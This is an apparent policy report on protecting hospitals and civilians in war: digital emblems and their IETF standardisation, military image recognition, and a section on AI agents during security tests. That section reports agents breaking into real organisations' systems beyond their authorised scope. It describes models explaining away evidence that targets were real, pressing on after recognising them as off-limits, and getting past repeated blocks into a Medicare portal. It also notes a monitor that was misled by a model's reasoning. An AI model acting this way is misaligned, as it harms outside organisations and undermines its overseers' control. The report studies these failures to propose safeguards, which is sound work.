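ADEM is probably the better starting point, because attackers can check it from outside and hospitals can add it to equipment they already have. It cannot prevent an administrator from reusing a marked address, but investigators can begin with the signatures. Tokens may be worth the extra trouble for a few important systems in places where neither side trusts the other's administrators.

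### From the ICRC project to the IETF

In 2020 the ICRC invited the Johns Hopkins laboratory and the Swiss-German center to propose designs. It described the options in a 2022 report. According to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC consulted states, experts, and Red Cross and Red Crescent organizations for nearly four years before it chose ADEM.

In October 2024, states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organizations adopted Resolution 2 by consensus at their 34th International Conference. The resolution provides useful political support by encouraging further work on a digital emblem, but it does not recognize an emblem or commit anyone to respecting one.

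The technical work moved to the IETF, which held an exploratory session in July 2024 and approved the charter of a working group called DIEM (Digital Emblems) in May 2025. Under the charter, published in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group must start with emblems that software finds through the DNS and that mark something that has a domain name. Printed codes, short-range radio tags and Bluetooth are out of scope. The group must complete its requirements first, then the architecture, then the protocol.

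Domain names cover only part of a hospital's equipment. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2025-diem-01* (2025), Michael Richardson argued at an October 2025 meeting that the group would also need internet addresses, and the requirements' coauthors did not object. ADEM already supports both. Laptops and phones remain a problem because they often have no fixed address.

The group has also argued about who or what may bear an emblem. At a July 2025 meeting, some participants wanted to include people and physical objects, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Much of the discussion concerned journalists. Chantal Joris, speaking for the free-expression group Article 19, feared that an emblem could make them targets. Rohan Mahy, one of the chairs, replied that a former head of protection at Reuters had argued for the work and that no journalist would have to use the emblem. Leif Johansson warned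 that an emblem on an object could be used for tracking. Linker opposed the wider scope because people and objects are much harder to represent in the DNS. A large majority agreed to concentrate on what the charter covers but leave room for uncontroversial additions.

The dispute continued in November, according to later minutes (IETF, 2025). The chairs said the group had not reached a consensus to focus on humanitarian uses, and a participant from the Freedom of the Press Foundation saw no current use for an emblem. Participants also could not agree whether the "bearer" was the hospital or its equipment. The July 2026 requirements avoid the term by distinguishing the "issuer", who controls a computer or service, from the "asset" that carries the emblem.

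The draft lets only organizations authorized by a state, another party to the conflict or another competent body issue the Geneva Conventions emblems. Most medical aid organizations use their own logos, even when they could get permission to use the red cross. Fainchtein and colleagues treat those logos as a separate use, so the first standard may not help every organization that needs one.

The draft also discusses hazardous waste, wetlands, wood packaging and other uses that have little to do with war. This breadth might attract more support and software, but it has probably slowed the work on hospitals. The charter scheduled the group's final review of the requirements for November 2025, but slides from the IETF (2026) show that the review was still underway on July 23, 2026. By then, *DNS Architecture Considerations for Digital Emblems* (Reid, 2026), *Digital Emblems* (Rosenberg, 2026)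 and *DIEM Architecture Example* (Jensen, 2026) had proposed architectures. The IETF listed these three and the two on ADEM as individual drafts, and the requirements remained the group's only official document.

A second standards body, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, notified DIEM in December 2025 of two projects on digital emblems. *DIEM at IETF 125* (Jennings and Mahy, 2026) proposed replying that the IETF is responsible for the technical framework. If there were two incompatible standards, an attacker who checks for only one kind of emblem would fail to recognize every hospital that uses only the other.

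### What exists today

No state has publicly adopted a digital emblem for use in war. In July 2026 the ICRC began a new phase of testing and standardization. At the launch, its director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said there was still no recognized digital emblem (La Télé, *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique*, 2026). Burkhalter reported that month that the ICRC had unveiled a prototype (*The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, 2026). ADEM's developers had already released a software library, a command-line tool and a browser extension.

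The next tests will cover how to deploy, detect and verify an emblem in real conditions. Microsoft plans to help with the experiments and to build the signal into tools for people who defend networks. That should make emblems easier to issue and monitor, but attackers are the people who most need to read them. One participant in DIEM complained in July 2025 that the group was hearing only from people who would display an emblem, although another said that members of armed forces had attended before.

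Samit D'Cunha of the ICRC told the group in November 2025 that NATO's cybersecurity command had tested ADEM, but the minutes don't include the results. A useful test would measure how often attackers found the emblems, how long the checks took and whether the defenders noticed them. The emblem was still a project in November 2026, when the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, selected it as an "outstanding case" of international cooperation online, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

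### Whether emblems would attract attacks

Emblems could also help attackers find hospitals. At the July 2025 meeting, Simone Onofri asked the group to consider people who would use emblems to map valuable targets. At 10,000 DNS lookups per second, a program could check 300 million domain names for emblems in a little over eight hours. Attackers can already find most large hospitals by name, so an emblem would add little to what they know. It would reveal more about a medical supply database or a small clinic's server with an uninformative name.

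Fainchtein and colleagues allow for designs in which a hospital sends its emblem only to certain requesters. But the hospital's server would then need some information about each requester, which conflicts with covert inspection, as Linker pointed out in the same meeting. Alternatively, each hospital could remove its emblem if the danger seems to outweigh the benefit. Removal would not help against someone who had already collected the emblem, so a hospital that expects to be targeted should probably not publish one at all.

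One of the ITU's projects takes an even greater risk. It would put emblems on industrial control systems that are wrongly exposed to the internet, to gain time to disconnect them. An emblem would point attackers to a machine that is unusually easy to reach.

Nobody yet knows whether digital emblems would increase or reduce attacks, because there is no record of their use in war. With the authorities' permission, researchers could set up identical decoy servers, put test emblems on half of them and compare how often hackers attack each group. The results would mainly reflect the behavior of criminals, but they would still be useful because criminals are the most likely to misuse the emblems in peacetime.

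### Getting states to agree

Attackers will have little reason to look for an emblem that their government does not recognize. States could add a digital emblem to Annex I of Additional Protocol I through the simplified procedure for revising technical rules, and Linker notes that the process could begin with an expert meeting convened by the ICRC. The change would not bind countries outside the protocol. But warring parties can agree on additional signals, and any government can order its cyber units to check for emblems without waiting for a treaty.

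Agreeing on who can authorize an emblem may be harder. A government might refuse to endorse a hospital in rebel-held territory. Under the July 2026 draft, the rebels could authorize the hospital as a party to the conflict, but the government's forces would then have to accept the rebels' key. An endorsement from a neutral organization could help if the organization had the staff to check which systems the hospital uses. The ICRC has left the question of who would certify humanitarian organizations to the project's new phase.

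### What a small clinic would need

A clinic that uses ADEM needs a domain name, a certificate, an endorsement and a safe place for its private key. It also has to renew the emblem, every month if it follows Linker's sample. If the only person who knows how to do this leaves, the emblem will soon expire. A health ministry or national Red Cross society could manage keys and renewals for many clinics, but a thief who broke into that office could steal all their keys.

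Shared hosting is a less obvious problem. A clinic may rent space on a server that also hosts shops and perhaps a military supplier at the same internet address. Under ADEM, an emblem for the clinic's domain name would cover every service at that address, so the clinic could not properly issue one. The hosting company could give the clinic its own address, which is easy with IPv6, the newer internet address system with far more addresses. But an attack that disabled the whole server would still shut down the clinic's services, so important medical systems would also need separate machines.

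Many clinics will not manage to set up a digital emblem, particularly during a war, so an attacker who finds no emblem still has to check what the computer does.

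## Whether AI agents on networks notice what they have entered

An AI agent built on a language model has to work out from text who owns each computer it reaches on a network. In 2026, several agents broke into outside organizations' computers during tests and research tasks. The law of war did not govern these incidents because it applies only in armed conflict. They are still useful evidence on recognition, since the agents entered systems they should have left alone.

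### What an agent could read

A domain name such as hospital.example is often the first clue. But many hospital machines have uninformative names or only a numerical address, and the public registration record for a rented server may list the hosting company instead of the hospital.

Files are more revealing. A server full of images in DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, very probably belongs to a medical organization. But an agent usually has to break in before it can list the files.

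A digital emblem could identify the hospital earlier, but only if the agent looks it up. Even then, the emblem is a request to stop that comes from the opponent's computer. Developers train agents to disregard instructions in web pages and files, because criminals plant instructions there to hijack agents. An agent could mistake a genuine emblem for such an attack unless its operator has told it what an emblem is and how to verify one.

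The operator can also list forbidden systems in the agent's instructions, so that the agent does not have to identify them itself. This works for a short list, but a register of 28,000 sites, the number notified in Yemen, belongs in separate software that checks each address.

### The incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models. All four happened during security exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional organization's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Their instructions also did not define which systems they were allowed to attack. The models attacked real systems in runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic does not identify any of the victims as a medical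 or aid organization.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time it thought the models had simply mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. It changed its mind after researchers replayed the logs by restarting a model partway through, altering what it had read, and counting how often it still attacked. The replays are better evidence than the models' own explanations, although they begin in the middle of an attack. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, access for a separate investigation.

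Another break-in did involve a health agency. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in September, Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. On June 18 the agent met "repeated blocks", found ways around them and entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It accessed public and non-public files, but apparently no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. In a war, a statistics portal would probably count as an ordinary civilian object, not a specially protected one like a hospital.

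OpenAI did not notify the agency until September 10, almost 12 weeks later. When an agent fails to recognize a protected site on a network, the mistake can stay hidden for months, whereas the staff of a bombed hospital know of an attacker's mistake at once.

### Failing to look for a sign

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 could not complete its task on the intended computer. It then found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional one. In its written reasoning, the model described the site as real but took the similar name as a sign that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the system or who had authorized the attack in only 1.5 percent of runs. In a different incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never questioned its authorization. In a war, an agent sent to attack a garrison's supply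 office could likewise attack the local hospital if both used the town's name.

The best remedy is a check outside the model. Ordinary software can hold each command addressed to a new computer until it has compared the address with the no-strike list, looked for an emblem and read the registration record. The software does this every time, whether or not the agent's reasoning covers whether the computer is protected.

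If a clinic is on no list and has no emblem, the software could require the agent to state who owns the system and who approved the attack. The wording of the question matters. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized, the model answered yes in 75 percent of cases. When researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not.

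### Explaining the sign away

Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the log, and they judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. At one point it wrote that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

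The model had been told there was no internet access, and it interpreted what it found to fit that claim. A military agent could make the same mistake if its briefing described a hospital's network as a supply command's. It might take patient lists for personnel files or decoys. Israeli officers misread the World Central Kitchen convoy in a similar way once they thought Hamas had hijacked it.

Training can reduce this tendency. Anthropic uses exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. When Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of the exercises out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers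 leaving them out a mistake.

A second model can also review the evidence without the first one's assumptions, but it should not be given the first one's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but about 1 percent when it could, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

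### Seeing the sign and going on

At one decision point in the replays, Anthropic added stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without the added evidence. An unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet did stop the model from using that route, but in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

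In one run, an internal Anthropic research model recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped attacking it. In replays from the same point, however, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, about half the runs would still be going after 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, an attack could continue indefinitely. A hospital's name on a login page is a similar sign, so seeing an agent stop there once is weak evidence that it would stop again.

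The agent in the Medicare break-in probably noticed that the portal belonged to a health agency, since it was looking for health spending data. Albanese said that it "didn't accept no for an answer", but he did not describe its reasoning, and it may have treated the blocks as technical faults. The government published 18 recommendations from its review in November without the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* tells the public not to test or try to access the agency's systems, including Medicare, but nothing indicates that the agent read it.

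An agent that continues after recognizing a protected system needs a hard block, where the operator's own equipment refuses the connection. The Medicare blocks were on the target's side, and the agent got around them. A block on the operator's side is stronger if the agent cannot change it. It can refuse connections to a list of protected addresses or, more safely, to everything except a list of approved targets. The approved list keeps an unlisted clinic out of reach, but a wrong entry on it would expose a hospital just as the old military code exposed the school in Minab.

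Agents also need a way to give up. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model ended the exercise in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the command to end the task did not work.

### How well agents obey written prohibitions

Anthropic's replays with Opus 4.7 included a rough equivalent of an emblem. Researchers inserted a registration record for a long-established business, a banner from the company's system stating that access was not permitted, or a more forceful note from the operator. They counted how often the model acted against the real company.

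| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The banner nearly eliminated the most harmful actions, which is encouraging for emblems. But in a fifth of runs the model still read pages or data, which at a hospital could include confidential records. The registration record made almost no difference, probably because the model already treated the company as real and assumed it had permission. The operator's note had firmer wording and came from a more trusted source, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of wording and source. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per row, which is too few to rule out occasional violations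 even after the note.

Prohibitions also weaken quickly. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in bounds. It stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55 percent when one turn came between them, and 40 percent when three turns did. An emblem that an agent reads once, on entering a hospital's network, may have little influence after the agent has moved through a few more machines. The outside check should therefore repeat its warning before every command.

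The problem extends beyond Claude. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute counted how often models tried to complete a task through an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action. Every model tried this at least once, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests.

Later models have done better. In a simulation based on the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 serious misbehavior flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. These low rates come from programming work, so they are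 weak evidence of how an agent would behave when ordered to attack.

Some effective commercial safeguards would be hard to use in a military operation. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have stopped the three incidents it studied most closely, but the exercise instructions triggered them before the models did anything wrong. An army that wanted to attack a network would have to remove or rewrite such filters. In a report on another break-in, quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make them over 100 times less prone to compromising infrastructure. A military would write its own instructions and have to measure their effect itself.

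### A test with digital emblems

Anthropic's banner was plain text with no signature to verify. To test digital emblems directly, researchers could build an isolated network containing a mock military supply office and a mock hospital, and order an agent to disable the supply office's database. Each run would randomly use one of these versions:

1. The hospital has no sign except its name and files.
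2. Its computers display a banner forbidding access.
3. They carry a valid digital emblem, but the agent's instructions do not mention emblems.
4. They carry the emblem, and the instructions tell the agent to check for one.
5. They carry the emblem, and outside software checks it and reports the result before every command.

In half the runs, the only route to the supply office should pass through the hospital, because avoiding the hospital shows little restraint when there is an easy way around it. The researchers should also vary how long the agent has been working when it reaches the hospital. Every version also needs an unmarked clinic, because agents that learn to look for emblems may begin to treat everything without one as a target.

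For each run, the researchers would record whether the agent retrieved the emblem, whether it treated the hospital as protected in its reasoning, and what it did next. Suppose it retrieves the emblem in 60 percent of runs, treats the hospital as protected in 80 percent of those, and then stops in 90 percent of the runs where it has done both. The agent would stop because of the emblem in 43 percent of all runs (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90). An outside check that always retrieved the emblem would raise this to 72 percent, while a hard block that always stopped the agent once it had treated the hospital as protected would raise it to only 48 percent. With real figures, developers would know which failure to fix first.

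An agent might correctly conclude that its network is simulated and attack a hospital on it for that reason. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Instructing the agent that the rules on protected systems also apply in exercises, as they do for soldiers in training, could reduce this problem. An agent that still attacked the hospital would then be breaking an explicit rule, whatever it had concluded about the network.

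## Judging protected status from appearance and behavior

When a clinic or a wounded soldier isn't on a list and has no emblem, software can recognize them only from how they look and what happens around them. It does this better for buildings and vehicles than for people, because a few seconds of movement can change whether a person is legally protected.

### How software learns to recognize a hospital

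Developers begin with a large set of overhead images in which people have drawn a box around each building and labeled it. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, predicts a label for each box. When a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts those numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the correct label. After many rounds, the network responds to patterns that go with each label. For hospitals, these might include several wings, a helipad and a covered entrance for vehicles. Nobody specifies these patterns, so developers can't easily tell which ones the network relies on. If most hospitals in the training images have large parking lots, the network may miss hospitals in cities where few patients own cars.

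A finished system usually works in two steps. A detector searches the image for buildings, vehicles or people and marks their positions, and a classifier then labels each one. Either step can cause a missed detection. For example, the detector may miss a clinic under trees, so the classifier never labels it.

The classifier gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into percentages:

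share of a label = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

Suppose a building scores 2 as a hospital, 1.5 as an office block and 0 as a barracks. The formula gives 57 percent for hospital, 35 percent for office block and 8 percent for barracks. The shares always add up to 100 percent, even if none of the labels is right. If the developers never included a label for field hospitals, the system has to label a row of medical tents as something else, possibly an army camp.

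These percentages can also be far too high. Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Daniel Simpson, the general who described it, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Good training data includes near misses. For software meant to spare hospitals, these would be hotels, headquarters and barracks that resemble hospitals. Such negative examples often matter as much as positive ones, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026). Pierson is a former head of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the US government.

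### Adding context

A single overhead image is often not enough to identify a building, so a system can add other information. A public map may show the building's name. Traffic may arrive at all hours, as at an emergency department, or a crowd of small figures may appear every weekday morning, as at a school. Pierson describes two functions that help. Change detection compares new images with a baseline, and could have picked out the new fence and sports field in Minab. Persistent monitoring follows vehicles and other objects over time.

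Observing activity takes time. A satellite that passes at the same hour each day may never record the start of lessons, and a school looks disused during the holidays. War also changes normal activity, as when a hospital near the front receives patients in military vehicles.

The following table gives some cues that software could use and some lawful targets that could produce the same cues.

| Protected person or place | Possible cues | What can look similar |
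|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Helipad, vehicles arriving day and night | A headquarters |
| School | Yard, sports field, morning crowds | A barracks with a parade ground |
| Aid warehouse | Trucks loading sacks and boxes | An army supply depot |
| Surrendering soldier | Raised hands, weapon on the ground | A soldier signaling to others |
| Wounded soldier | Lying still, hands empty | A soldier taking cover |
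| Medic | Kneeling over someone, carrying a stretcher | Soldiers moving ammunition |

Some of these pairs differ only in details that a drone may not capture, such as what is in the boxes.

### Tests on satellite images

The best-known public test of this kind of recognition uses *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2018), a collection of more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries. It covers 62 kinds of site, including hospitals, educational institutions, places of worship and military facilities. Each image comes with its date, location and sun angle, which software can use as clues.

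Mark Pritt and Gary Chern of the defense company Lockheed Martin built a system for a contest based on these images. It combined several networks, used the extra clues and labeled 83 percent of sites correctly. It reached 95 percent or better in 15 categories, so it must have scored below 83 percent in others. A wind farm looks like little else, but a hospital can look like an office block or a university. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to how many hospitals such a system would miss.

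Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) reused the images in *WILDS*, a set of tests that measure how well software works in new conditions. They trained a network on older images and tested it on images from 2016 onward. It classified about 53 percent of the images correctly overall but only about 32 percent of those from Africa, which had few examples in the training set. A military that relied on such a network would probably miss more clinics in Sudan than in Poland.

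All these networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models instead take an image and a question and answer in words, so an analyst can ask one whether a building might be a clinic and what supports that reading. The analyst can also give it a map or a photograph of a street sign. Early results on satellite images were poor. In *GEOBench-VLM* (2025), by Danish, Munir and colleagues, the best model answered about 42 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing.

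Models have improved a great deal since then, so that score is out of date. There seems to be no public test of how often a 2026 model misses hospitals or schools in wartime imagery, where buildings may have lost their roofs and staff may be working in tents.

### Accuracy in military use

Military software has had the same trouble with unfamiliar surroundings. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says its first algorithms, used in Somalia, were wrong more than half the time. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*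 (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the algorithms used in Ukraine were at first poorly adapted to snow and tanks, and that engineers retrained them overnight.

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Air Force Times was still quoting these numbers in March 2026, and no newer official figures seem to be public.

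Internal figures probably exist, because NGA has a scheme for judging the accuracy and reliability of such models, as MeriTalk reported when Maven had just over 20,000 active users. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The 2024 figures may badly understate what the current software can do. However, Pierson warns that American procurement tends to freeze a model when officials approve it, even though new camouflage and equipment can quickly make it obsolete.

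Even current figures might reveal little about how well Maven recognizes protected sites, since its original task was to find vehicles, equipment and other tactical objects. An army could have excellent scores for detecting tanks without ever having measured detection of clinics. Patients can die if the software overlooks a hospital, whereas overlooking a tank means losing a target.

The Ukrainian drone company Aero Center leaves the final targeting decision to a human operator, partly to protect civilians. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

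### A correct detection in Barisha

Correctly detecting an object does not establish that it is a lawful target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that he and the two men, his friends, were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

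Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but nothing in Shabibi's account suggests that it had any information about the men inside. Its alert drew attention to them during a raid, when an unexpected car could easily look like a threat. Software that detects more objects without assessing their status can endanger people whom observers would otherwise have missed.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. According to the article's headline, harm increased. The result is a useful check on claims that AI makes strikes safer, but a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the software's effect. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased the harm by itself.

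### Surrender, wounds and medical work

A surrendering soldier may be visible for only a few seconds, and much of the evidence of surrender comes from the soldier's hands. At 2,000 meters, each pixel of a small drone's camera may cover 0.2 meters, so a hand is smaller than one pixel. A rifle 0.9 meters long appears as a streak of four or five pixels, and a crutch or shovel can look the same.

At closer range, software can locate the shoulders, elbows and wrists in each frame of a video and classify how they move. The ICRC doubts that this is enough to judge whether someone is protected. A soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands could produce much the same readings as one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Countries also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France regard it as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate.

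The philosopher Nathan Wood is more optimistic. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he argues that an attacker does not have to guess at hidden intentions, because the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. The recognized gestures also tend to involve giving up the means to fight, such as dropping a weapon, which a camera can record. Wood adds that some existing weapons can already recognize surrender, citing reports about South Korean sentry guns.

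Those reports are weak evidence. Wood's note says only that the guns "are claimed" to recognize several signs of surrender, and gives no error rates. A fixed gun watching a guarded strip of land also has an easier task than a drone over a village.

An agreed signal might help autonomous systems recognize surrender more than a better camera would. In 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to a drone, and some have since done so with an operator watching the video. Software could be designed to detect the same sequence of actions. It would still have to spare soldiers who had never seen the instructions and surrendered in another way, because the law does not prescribe a single way to surrender.

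Wounds are even harder to judge, since a wounded person may not signal at all. The ICRC's examples include lying unconscious, gesturing incoherently in pain, and moving toward the enemy's lines in search of medical care. The last of these could look like an advance. Wood points out that wounded soldiers are protected only if they are also unable to put up a defense. Software would therefore have to judge what an injured person can still do, and a person lying motionless might be a sniper rather than a casualty.

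The most relevant testing comes from medicine. In the Triage Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, drones and ground robots examine mock casualties for severe bleeding, trouble breathing and other signs of injury. The robots are meant to help medics decide whom to treat first, but similar sensors could help a weapon recognize someone who can no longer fight. Unlike a missile, however, the robots can move in close and take time over each casualty.

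Medical work has a few distinctive scenes, such as two people carrying a stretcher, but aid work has almost none. It consists largely of driving, loading things and meeting people, as does preparing a bombing.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla through Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Corolla.

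The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organization. He gave colleagues a lift, collected a laptop and filled containers with water to take home. The observers thought one of his stops was an Islamic State safe house and the containers held explosives. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, the crew fired a missile that killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

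General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks later, after The New York Times had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews. An Air Force review then attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. It also found that the drone's video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch.

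The observers had good cameras and hours to watch. They correctly detected a car, a bag, containers and several men, but they started out believing the driver was a bomber, and each errand seemed to confirm it. A classifier trained on analysts' interpretations of earlier footage would probably learn the same mistake.

Maven played no part in the strike. Kraus quotes a Maven team member's claim that the ten civilians would have survived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. The claim is plausible for the child in the courtyard, since software can search every frame for people without fatigue. It is much less plausible for the hours before, when the observers misinterpreted what Ahmadi was doing.

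Better use of other information might have helped more. Checking the car and its stops against aid organizations' offices and vehicles could have connected the car or one of the stops to Nutrition and Education International. The Air Force review recommended having someone in the room whose job is to challenge the main interpretation. A language model could help by listing innocent explanations for each observation, as long as the people in charge had time to read them.

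### How often people misidentify civilians

Kabul was an unusually well-documented case of a common error. Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organization that advises the military, has spent years studying how forces that try to follow the law still kill civilians. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which Lewis coauthored, summarizes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents. The vast majority resulted from human error, though in some of them, commanders knew that civilians might die and judged the military gain to be worth it.

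In these errors, attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. In cases of mistaken identity, they had often linked intelligence to the wrong person or place, or read hostile intent into ordinary behavior. The Kabul strike involved both errors, as observers mistook Ahmadi for a fighter and missed the child.

Software could probably do more to keep crews from overlooking people than from misidentifying them. Computers are reasonably good at detecting people in video, and a warning that someone has entered the area is easy to check. Avoiding mistaken identity requires interpreting behavior, and software may have no better information for that than the crew does.

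Devitt and colleagues found similar patterns in mistaken attacks on hospitals. Most of the mistaken hospital attacks by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen happened during dynamic targeting, when forces choose targets at short notice, as the American crew did in Kunduz. Crews then have little time to consult a list or study a building, which is a good argument for automatic checks, since those take seconds.

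The analysis can cover only recorded incidents. When a military rejects a claim, as in Barisha, the error behind it may never be classified. Crews may be particularly unlikely to discover that they misidentified someone, because the dead look like the fighters they expected to find.

### Software that can only veto an attack

Jason Scholz and the ethicist Jai Galliott have proposed a limited role for machine judgment, which they call "minimally-just AI". People choose the target, and the software's only power is to stop an attack on something clearly protected. If a missile's camera detected a red cross or a person surrendering, the missile would turn away or disable itself. They contrast this with "maximally-just AI", which would judge whether an attack as a whole was lawful, including whether the expected civilian losses were excessive. They consider the minimal version achievable with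 existing technology.

The advantage of a veto is that its failures are mostly tolerable. If the software overlooks a hospital, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. If it mistakes a bunker for a hospital, the attacker loses a chance to strike. A system that catches even half of mistaken attacks would save lives, provided people remain as careful as before.

Software that flags protected sites may add little protection if crews come to rely on it. Suppose a crew catches 80 percent of its own mistaken attacks on hospitals, and the software catches 70 percent of the rest. Then 6 percent get through (0.20 × 0.30). If the crew relies on the software and catches only 40 percent, 18 percent get through (0.60 × 0.30), almost as many as the 20 percent without any software. One officer told Manson how he approved Maven's conclusions in rapid succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."),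 so the danger is realistic.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had designed a more ambitious system in the 2000s with funding from the US Army. Its "ethical governor" sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. The governor encodes the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement as logical constraints, and the robot may fire only if no constraint forbids the attack and at least one requires it.

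Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real event in 2006, a drone found a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack, as intended, because they were in a cemetery. But the simulation supplied the facts that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery, so it did not test whether a robot could determine either fact from its own sensors. Recognition remains harder than deciding what to do afterward, which is the part the governor handles.

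### The dispute over machine judgment

The ICRC objects to leaving these judgments to machines. It argues that protected status depends on assessments of context and values that nobody can reduce to numbers. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy is taking part in the fighting and becomes a lawful target. The two would look identical even on a better camera.

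Article 36, a British organization that scrutinizes weapons, argued in a 2019 paper that detecting a firearm is never enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with information about clothing, gestures and location. It also warned that software could treat men of fighting age as suspects, as some American drone strikes appeared to do. It cited Arkin's governor as an "imaginary techno-fix", a promised future technology that distracts from present problems.

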